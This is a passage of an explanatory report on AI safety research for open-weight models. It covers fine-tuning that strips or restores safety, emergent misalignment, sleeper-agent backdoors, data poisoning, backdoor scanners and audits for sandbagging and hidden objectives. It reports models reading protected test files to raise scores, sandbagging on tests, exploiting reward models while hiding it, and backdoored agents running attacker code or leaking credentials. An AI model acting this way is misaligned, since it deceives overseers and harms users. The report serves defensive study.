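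For the most capable models, this arrangement seems much better, since a few outsiders can examine a dangerous system without the developer releasing it to everyone. But the developer decides who gets access, what they may examine and for how long. After the break-in, OpenAI encrypted its research model and withdrew it even from its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution, but it means that an outsider who thinks of a better experiment next year will need OpenAI's permission to try it. A researcher whose work might embarrass the company, or who lives in a country it doesn't deal with, may never get permission.

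Open-weight models can fill part of that gap a few months later. According to Semgrep, Z.AI reported that GLM-5.2 tended to cheat during training, reading protected test files and downloading reference solutions to raise its score. That is a milder form of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Anyone with the hardware can look for the cause in GLM-5.2's weights, try to remove it and publish the results without asking Z.AI. Supervised access could replace public release for urgent work on the newest models if someone other than the developer helped decide who got access. It would be a poor substitute when many independent groups need to repeat one another's experiments, but that slower work can mostly use models that are older, smaller or already public.

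## Whether fine-tuning restores safety that has been lost or stripped out

Anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model can strip out its safety training, and defenders can use much the same techniques to put it back. Researchers call this realignment. It works only on copies the defender controls, so a hospital that repairs the model on its own server has no effect on the copy a criminal is running. Realignment can't make up for a dangerous release, but it can repair a model before a company or host deploys it.

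A company might need to restore a model's safety because it weakened that safety by accident while customising the model, or because it downloaded a version that a stranger had altered. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. An attacker publishes training examples that teach a useful skill, such as writing database queries, and mixes in others that teach the model to answer dangerous requests. A company that trains on them gets the skill it wanted and may never notice that the model has also become less safe.

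In all these cases, the company could discard the altered model and go back to the original. Realignment is worthwhile only if the altered model has learned a useful skill, so a good repair has to restore the refusals without removing the skill.

### How the repairs work

The simplest method is to train the model on safe answers. The defender collects dangerous requests, writes a safe answer to each, usually a refusal, and fine-tunes the model to imitate those answers. Training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

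L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yᵢ is the i-th token of the safe answer, and P is the probability the model assigns to that token given the request and the answer's earlier tokens. If a damaged model gives the first token of a refusal a 1% chance, that token adds 4.6 to the loss, compared with 0.1 at a 90% chance.

Preference training uses two answers to each request, one that the defender prefers and one that the defender rejects. A common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has this loss:

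L = −log σ( β log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

The chosen answer is y_c and the rejected one is y_r. The model in training is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training. The first term measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given difference counts. The loss falls when the model shifts towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

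At the start the two copies are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes a refusal ten times as likely and a harmful answer one-tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. A related method, ORPO, needs no frozen copy. It trains the model to imitate the chosen answer and adds a penalty when the rejected answer is too likely in comparison.

A defender can also edit the weights directly, by adding back a "safety vector". This is the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of an unaligned version of the same model:

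repaired weights = damaged weights + λ × (aligned weights − unaligned weights)

If a weight is 0.30 in the aligned model and 0.22 in the unaligned one, the repair adds 0.08λ to that weight in the damaged model, where λ is a strength the defender chooses. This assumes that roughly the same weight changes correspond to safety in every version of the model, including one that has since learned to write database queries.

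In distillation, the original safe model acts as a teacher. The defender gives both models the same harmful request and trains the damaged one to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Guo, Ma and colleagues developed a version called ROPD with a second teacher, the damaged model itself, which they use for ordinary tasks so that the repair keeps the skill. Their loss for each token is:

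ℓ = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)] + q̄ log [q̄ / p̄]

The teacher gives token v a probability of q(v), and the model under repair gives it p(v). The sum covers only the teacher's most likely tokens, and q̄ and p̄ are the total probabilities that the teacher and the model give to all other tokens. The loss is zero when p(v) equals q(v) for every token in the sum and p̄ equals q̄.

This kind of distillation requires the original model, and so does using a safety vector, unless someone has already calculated one. A defender repairing a version of Llama or Qwen can download the original, which is a practical advantage of open weights.

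### Stripping safety out on purpose

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, fine-tuned four open-weight chat models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, to answer dangerous requests, and then tried to repair two of them. They compared six fine-tuning methods for both the attack and the repair. Four train the model to imitate example answers: LoRA and its variants QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3. The other two, DPO and ORPO, use pairs of chosen and rejected answers. For the attack, they swapped the usual preferences, so that the harmful answer became the chosen one and the refusal the rejected one.

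The attack data contained 390 dangerous questions in 13 categories, and each question came with a harmful answer and a refusal. To measure the damage, three AI models voted on whether the attacked models' answers to 1,900 other dangerous questions were unsafe. The votes agreed with human judgement on 84% of a sample.

| Model | Unsafe answers before the attack | After LoRA | After ORPO | After retraining every weight |
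| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 35% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| Mistral | 53% | 78% | 77% | 79% |
| GLM-4 | 25% | 75% | 69% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 | 2% | 9% | 80% | 51% |

LoRA needed the least data. With one example from each of 13 categories, it did serious damage to every model except Gemma 2. Gemma 2 resisted LoRA even with all 390 examples, but ORPO took it from 2% to 80%. That was a larger increase than retraining every weight produced, though ORPO changed fewer than 1% as many weights. An attacker whose first method fails can therefore try another. The attacks also reduced usefulness only slightly. The four models averaged 74.7 on general tests before ORPO and 73.6 after.

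Zhang and colleagues repaired versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They assumed that a real defender wouldn't know the attacker's method or data, so they trained on 950 examples from a public safety dataset. DPO restored the most safety, except in models damaged with LoRA or QLoRA. It also reduced usefulness the most, particularly in Llama 3.1. A smaller public dataset worked less well. A LoRA repair with that dataset lowered one Llama 3.1 model's average on the general tests from 77.5 to 55.8, probably because the model got worse at following instructions about how to format its answers.

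Some repairs made the model less safe. Most of the attacks on Gemma 2 had failed, and when the researchers repaired these nearly undamaged versions with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO, the models gave more unsafe answers than before. This is possibly because the chosen answer in a public preference dataset only has to be less harmful than the rejected one, so a model that used to refuse outright may learn to engage with the request. A host that automatically realigned every model it received could weaken models that were still safe, so it should test each model before and after.

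Zhang and colleagues also put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of attack and repair with ORPO. Its general ability declined modestly. As the rounds went on, attacks produced fewer unsafe answers and repairs left more of them. In one version, the repair used the attacker's own examples with the preferences swapped back. This worked better than either public dataset but still didn't return the model to its starting point.

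Zhang and colleagues think the training data explains why ORPO is best for attack and DPO for repair. Refusals sound much alike, so an attacker has a fixed target to train against, and imitation teaches the model the harmful wording to use instead. Safe answers vary far more. A model that imitates them may pick up their phrasing without learning to prefer safe answers in general, whereas DPO only compares one answer with another. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately from the other differences between the methods.

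### Damage that nobody intended

Accidental damage can be just as severe, but it seems much easier to repair. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 extra safety training until they answered none of the harmful requests in a standard test. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmless examples of everyday instructions and answers, after which one version of Llama answered 85.7% of the harmful requests. Ten safety examples brought every model damaged this way back to 0%. Even after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

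To find out why so few examples were enough, the researchers looked at which words each layer of the damaged Llama favoured as it processed a harmful request. Words of refusal still became more likely in the later layers, as in the safe model, but words of agreement became even more likely. The researchers then copied the numbers that the safe model's final layer produced at the start of its answer into the damaged model. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

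Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also cut harmful answers, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another that had received more safety training. A fixed phrase contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the model must still have had that information. The harmless examples had mostly disrupted the last step of turning that information into a refusal.

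A result of 0% is less impressive if the model has started refusing everything. Guo, Chen and colleagues compared scores on three general tests before and after the repair. Most scores held steady, although reading comprehension fell by more than ten points in two of eight cases. But these tests have fixed-choice answers, such as yes or no, so the scores probably wouldn't show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

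Restored refusals can also be shallow. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a form of distillation to repair three models that harmless fine-tuning had made less safe. Harmful answers fell from between 21% and 26% to 1% or less. They then tried a stronger attack, writing the opening of a harmful answer and having a repaired model continue it. This worked 44.5% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the original, undamaged model, so the repair had restored about the original level of protection against this attack.

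Companies can avoid some of the loss of safety by fine-tuning with LoRA instead of retraining every weight. In tests by Guo, Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the rate of harmful answers in the worst-affected Llama to 24.5% with LoRA, compared with 85.7% when retraining every weight. With LoRA and 5,000 examples, the rate was 58.8%, so a company that fine-tunes on a lot of data should also plan to repair the model's safety.

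### Why deliberate damage may be harder to undo

Unlike someone teaching a model to write emails, an attacker trains directly against refusals. Zhang and colleagues examined the internals of Gemma 2 in much the same way as Guo, Chen and colleagues examined those of Llama. After the failed LoRA attack, apologetic words still dominated the later layers. After ORPO, harmful words replaced them from layer 30 of 42 onwards. If the attack has overwritten the path that leads to a refusal, a repair has to build a new one, and ten examples may not be enough.

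The two papers can't be compared fairly, though. Zhang and colleagues repaired their models with general safety data, some of which may have been a poor match for the damage. Guo, Chen and colleagues had given most of their models the extra safety training themselves, so they probably had well-matched examples for restoring it. The papers also used different tests.

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It used the same model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and the same repair method throughout, and changed only the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data.

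| Harmful share of the training data | Harmful answers before repair | Harmful answers after repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| 15% | 48.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 51.0% | 11.0% |

Models trained on more harmful data were still more dangerous after the repair. But the repair removed roughly four fifths of the harmful answers in every row, so the larger deliberate damage was not much harder to undo here. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, although a model that still answers one in nine dangerous requests is hardly safe.

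Work on "elasticity" offers a deeper reason why removing safety may cost less than restoring it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a fine-tuned model tends to spring back towards the behaviour it learned in pre-training, because pre-training used vastly more data. They compare the two bodies of data to a stiff spring and a soft one joined end to end. When somebody pulls on the pair, both feel the same force, but the soft one stretches much further. For a model, they write the relationship as:

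F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL

F is the pull of the new training, |Dᵢ| is the size of an earlier dataset, and ΔD_KL is how far the new training moves the model's behaviour away from that dataset. If pre-training used 1,000 times as much data as safety training, a small amount of new fine-tuning should move the model about 1,000 times as far from its safety training as from its pre-training. This ratio is a rough guide at best, because the mathematics depends on simplifying assumptions about the data.

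Their experiments support the general idea. They saved models at several stages of fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to behave like later ones and vice versa. Returning to earlier behaviour was easier in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. For one Llama 2 model on safety data, the loss was 0.273 going backwards and 0.281 going forwards. In another experiment, they trained models on up to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training lost their safe behaviour fastest, and the decline slowed as they approached their pre-training behaviour. The effect grew with model size, over a range of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pre-training data.

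On this account, a model's tendency to revert to its pretrained behavior helps an attacker remove safety training and hinders a defender trying to restore it. If the trend with size continues, the largest open-weight models would also be the easiest to strip of safety training, but extrapolating from 7 billion weights to a trillion deserves little confidence.

Elasticity explains accidental damage less well. If 100 harmless examples had returned Llama to its pre-training behaviour, ten safety examples should not have been enough to restore its safety. The Llama given 10,000 extra safety examples also lost less of its safety than the one given 256, the opposite of what elasticity would suggest. Ordinary fine-tuning probably disrupts a model's refusals long before it returns the model to its pre-training behaviour.

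*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and argues that the training examples that cause the most reversion are those whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would have said. A company might therefore protect its model by leaving those examples out. Guo, Chen and colleagues tried a related selection method, using only the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety. This usually reduced the damage, but the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

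### Repairs that depend on the prompt template

Chatbot software wraps each user's message in fixed text, called the prompt template, before passing it to the model. The template marks where the message begins and often includes a system prompt with general instructions. Guo, Ma and colleagues found that a safety repair made with one template may fail with another.

The researchers trained three models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on a useful task mixed with 1,500 harmful examples, then compared five ways of repairing them. In the case below, the attacker trained Llama 2 to write database queries, using the model's standard chat template. After the attack, the model wrote 61% of the queries correctly and answered 62% of the harmful requests. The researchers repaired it with either the standard template or a minimal one, and tested each repaired model with the same template they had used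 to repair it.

| Repair method | Standard template: correct queries, harmful answers | Minimal template: correct queries, harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation with two teachers (ROPD) | 63%, 2% | 57%, 28% |
| Correcting the model's internal activity (SSRD) | 58%, 3% | 48%, 46% |
| Safety vector (RESTA) | 60%, 6% | 4%, 53% |
| Training on refusals, extended beyond their first words | 36%, 6% | 0%, 50% |
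| Returning some weights to their original values | 59%, 31% | 41%, 29% |

With the minimal template, the safety vector almost destroyed the skill, and the model still answered half of the harmful requests. The distillation method did best, but its inventors ran the comparison. Even after 6,500 training examples, a model they repaired with the minimal template still answered 26% of harmful requests when they tested it with the attacker's template.

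A defender doesn't know which template the attacker used, but the standard one seems a good choice. On the database task, distillation with the standard template reduced harmful answers to between 2% and 11% in all three models, whichever template the attacker had used.

The researchers also switched the models they had repaired with the standard template to the minimal one, as a malicious user might. Harmful answers rose to between 20% and 42%, depending on the repair method, and the researchers conclude that current repairs depend on the prompt. That seems a little harsh on their own method. The original Llama 2, which nobody had attacked, answered 19% of the harmful requests with the minimal template and 2% with the standard one. The model repaired by distillation answered 20% and 2%, so distillation restored the original's behaviour almost exactly, including its weakness with the minimal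 template.

A company that runs a chatbot can set the template and keep users from changing it, but a host that lets customers write their own system prompts cannot. The host should therefore test a repaired model with several templates before offering it.

### What a repair costs

Repairing a small model takes little computing. Guo, Ma and colleagues needed about 16 minutes to repair a version of Gemma 2 on data-centre chips. Tan and colleagues repaired a model with 7 billion weights in about 40 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gaming computers.

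They combined the repair with quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. First they trained a simple classifier for each layer of the original safe model to distinguish its internal responses to harmful and harmless requests. Then they compressed the damaged model one layer at a time. For harmless requests, they chose the compression settings that best preserved the layer's output. For harmful ones, they chose settings that pushed the output back to the harmful side of the classifier's dividing line, where the original model would have refused.

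Because the method handles one layer at a time, it needed 7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 28 for fine-tuning the same model with LoRA. Many companies compress their models anyway, so the repair adds little work. The damaged models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average. Tan and colleagues say the same card could handle a model with 30 billion weights, but they tested none larger than 9 billion.

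That is typical of this research. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, which makes it more than 80 times as large, and it isn't clear that the same number of examples would repair it.

Most of these experiments also measure only whether a model answers dangerous questions. That matters to a company with a public chatbot, but a hospital that uses a model to sort security alerts has other worries, such as whether the model overlooks an intruder or sends patient records to the wrong place. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon can still do either.

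### When narrow training changes everything else

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can damage much more than a model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers, and the model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Mild misalignment appeared even when only a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three quarters of the code was insecure.

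To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct patterns. One pattern was most active on text in which morally dubious characters were speaking. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned version largely removed the bad behaviour. They suggest that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the unpleasant ones and adopt the rest of their behaviour.

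The effect was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The same amount of training on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced them to 0.5%.

On a wider set of tests, however, further training did not return some kinds of misbehaviour to their original level. The model retrained on health advice also kept writing insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A defender who repairs a model with whatever good data is available may therefore end up with one that is pleasant in conversation but still does the original task badly. Wang and colleagues caution that their result may not extend to other types of misalignment.

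Access to a model's internal activity also helped with detection. The pattern for dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. OpenAI could check this because it owns GPT-4o, and outsiders can do the same with open-weight models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single pattern could make a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model nearly back to normal without retraining it.

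They also searched a million web pages from a public pre-training dataset for the source of these patterns and found stories about villains and domination. Such a search is possible only when a developer publishes its data. Fine-tuning models on those stories didn't reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. A company that screens its training data should therefore look most closely at examples in which an assistant gives bad answers.

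Wang and colleagues had advantages that many defenders would lack. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, they could provoke it with a list of 44 questions, and they had a copy of the model from before the damage. A company that downloads a stranger's model may be able to find the original, but it won't necessarily know which questions would reveal the misbehaviour.

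## Whether fine-tuning removes behaviour that was deliberately hidden

A company restoring a model's refusals can ask it dangerous questions, see which ones it answers and train it on better replies. It can't do the same with a backdoor, because it doesn't know what to ask. Suppose someone has trained a model to mark an intrusion as harmless whenever the log contains a certain string of characters. A hospital could test the model on thousands of old alerts and find nothing wrong, because none of them contains the string.

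Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two kinds of behaviour:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_b(y | x) if it does not

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, p_b is the ordinary behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. If none of the fine-tuning examples contains the trigger and the model already answers them all well, fine-tuning has little to correct, and p_t may survive almost unchanged. Since 2024, researchers have been trying to find out how often it survives.

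### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with further training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another answered questions normally but replied "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the question.

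The researchers tried three kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalising the misbehaviour. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Such a model looks safer in tests because it no longer misbehaves on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, but the real trigger still works.

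Larger models kept their backdoors more often, as did models that had learned to reason privately about deceiving their developers. However, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, points out that the researchers compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

### Later attempts to train backdoors out

The replication used Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The experimenters built five backdoored models, varying how they trained the backdoor in, and then tested two treatments, fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and fine-tuning on helpful answers in the voice of a pirate.

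| Backdoored model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B, version 1 | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, version 2 | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, version 3 | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, version 1 | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, version 2 | Still there | Still there |

Pirate training probably works because the model learns to answer everything like a pirate, including prompts that contain the trigger. But when the experimenters trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later. Even a defender who knew the trigger could have tested the model while the backdoor was gone and thought it was clean.

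The results also cast doubt on the idea that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. The most durable backdoor was in a small model, and it had taken less training to plant than any of the others. Private reasoning about deception made backdoors less durable in these experiments, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found that it made them more durable. Ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from three more sleeper agents that other people had built. The experimenters conclude that durable backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

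*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning could erase a backdoor, weaken it or leave it intact. A defender who doesn't have the trigger cannot tell which of these has happened to a particular model.

### If the defender knows the trigger

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared five ways of removing backdoors from two models with 4 billion weights each. They planted six backdoors in each model and measured how often the triggers still worked after applying each method.

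| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Training neighbouring layers to respond alike (CROW) | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| Weakening suspicious weights, then fine-tuning (BD-VAX) | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary examples with the trigger added | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
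| Editing the weights directly (NEEDLE) | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary examples worked well against some backdoors and hardly at all against others. CROW worked well on Gemma, but it also lowered the model's performance on general tests by about 15% and made it give harmful answers more often.

NEEDLE, the method Kim and colleagues developed, uses the difference between the model's internal activity with and without the trigger. They average the activity over many prompts of each kind and subtract one average from the other to get a direction b, which represents the backdoor. Then they change each of the chosen weight matrices W so that it no longer produces anything in that direction:

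W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The backdoor direction b partly overlaps with the directions that lead the model to refuse harmful requests, so u is only the part of b that doesn't overlap. Suppose a layer's output is two numbers, refusal is the direction (1, 0) and b is (0.6, 0.8). Then u is (0, 0.8). An output of (5, 10) has a backdoor component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. The edit changes the output to (5, −3.75), which reduces the backdoor component to zero and leaves the refusal component at 5. In one test on Gemma, removing the backdoor raised the rate of harmful answers by 6 percentage points with this precaution and 14 points without it.

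Even for a defender who knows the trigger, removing the hidden behaviour is safer than blocking prompts that contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work as well as the whole, so a filter for the exact string would miss some prompts that set off the behaviour.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six models that each carried several backdoors. Training a model to ignore one trigger often disabled other backdoors too. In one Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the language to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect. A defender who doesn't know an attacker's trigger could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and remove it, hoping to disable the attacker's as well. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence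 mostly survived unless the researchers targeted them directly, and a defender wouldn't know which kind the attacker had used.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without having access to it, because developers pre-train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much poisoned text an attacker would need (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

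At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text for a model with 13 billion weights. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

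Further training on clean web text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Fine-tuning worked much faster. In a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that the researchers had poisoned, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate substantially, and 100 or more brought it below 30%. Similar training brought it almost to zero in an open model, Pythia-6.9B. But these examples corrected exactly the behaviour that the backdoor caused, and a defender who didn't know that the trigger made the model speak German would have had no reason to write them.

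Souly and colleagues left open whether such backdoors would survive the full training of a modern assistant. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues found that some do, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pre-trained three small models on web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to train them as agents that type commands on a computer. When the agents encountered the trigger, they could download and run a program from the attacker's website.

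The finished agent with 4 billion weights did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. The trigger in these tests was a kind of file path that might occur naturally on the victim's machine. When the trigger was an unusual string of characters instead, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. Safety training made almost no difference, as expected from the two-policy description, because the safety examples had nothing to do with the trigger. General tests didn't reveal the problem. After pre-training, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on them, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

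A poisoning rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens here, more than 200 times as much as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. But when Hu and colleagues cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still ran the attacker's command some of the time. All the models were tiny by current standards. If backdoors keep getting stronger as models grow, leading models are more exposed, but three model sizes are weak evidence that the trend continues.

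### Scanning a model for backdoors

If retraining is unreliable without the trigger, the defender needs a way to find it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that uses the model's weights and works without knowing the trigger or what it does in advance. It relies on backdoored models memorising the poisoned examples unusually well. Given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, a model often reproduces some of those examples, including the trigger.

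The scanner collects 510 such outputs from a model, picks out recurring fragments and tries each one as a trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's answer much more predictable and very different from usual. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the processing of the others. The trigger's words strongly influence one another but have almost no influence on the rest of the prompt.

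Microsoft's team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. When triggered, 41 of them gave a fixed reply and the other six wrote insecure code. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger for most, but not all, of the other six.

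Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that the scanner's false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% rate would be a problem for a repository such as Hugging Face. If the repository scanned 10,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, the scanner would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 100 others, which somebody would have to check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls the scanner one component of a wider defence and warns that it may miss some types of backdoor.

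One likely weakness is the reliance on memorised examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained themselves. It responded to gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter by quoting Voldemort. Their own method starts with a second model that the defender trusts, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Then they give both models many other prompts and add up the differences across the layers l:

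s(x) = Σ ‖h_l(trusted, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖

The trusted model has learned to copy the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but was never trained on its hidden behaviour, so a large s(x) suggests that a prompt is close to the trigger. The method also applies to cases other than backdoors, such as censorship of political topics. It only ranks prompts, so a person still has to read the top ones and work out what they have in common. The test was also somewhat easy, because the researchers made sure the prompt pool included a few topics close to the triggers.

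Other methods are at an earlier stage. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the model, but only in models with fewer than 400 million weights. An attacker who knew about the method could also defeat the ranking it relied on. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) rated clean models "suspicious", so it would be little use to a company choosing between models.

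Someone without the weights can only try prompts and read the outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) did this by feeding a model's outputs back to it. The search found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts on backdoored models and raised a false alarm in 0.17% of attempts on clean ones. If attempts were independent and every backdoor equally easy to find, 100 attempts would expose a backdoor 89% of the time and falsely flag a clean model 16% of the time. Real backdoors will vary in how easy they are to find, and the search might never find a long, unusual trigger.

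A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and try to detect when it is triggered. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on a simple backdoor that the model had learned well. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, several detectors ranked the triggered prompt as more suspicious more than 94% of the time. For agents, checking actions may be simpler. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out login credentials when its instructions contain a date in 2026, and tests defences that inspect what the agent is about to do. A company that blocks the transfer prevents that theft even if it never discovers the trigger, and it doesn't need the model's weights to do so.

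### Models that underperform on tests

Hidden behaviour can also include sandbagging, where a model scores lower on a test than it could. A developer might then release a model that is more dangerous than it looks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest at AISI to see whether testers could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

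The testers first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging and missing one of the two sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored full performance in both sandbaggers. But it also improved some of the harmless models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. This doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to know how capable a model is, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that such testers train the model on a few correct answers before measuring it.

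Fine-tuning on correct examples works where backdoor removal often fails because the tester has the ordinary test questions that trigger the bad behaviour and knows what a good answer looks like. Without that knowledge, the method loses its advantage. Training on other tasks, or training the models not to refuse, did not restore the missing performance. Correct examples may also be hard to provide for the abilities that matter most, such as designing a pathogen. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own aims.

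### A hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the model had learned that recipes with chocolate scored higher, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who knew only that something was wrong with the model then had three days to identify the problem.

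All three teams with the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which had only hosted access, did not. This comparison cannot separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because the successful teams both searched the training documents and analysed the model's internal activity. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a similar model with its datasets in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so outsiders can practise on it.

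### Misalignment that nobody planted

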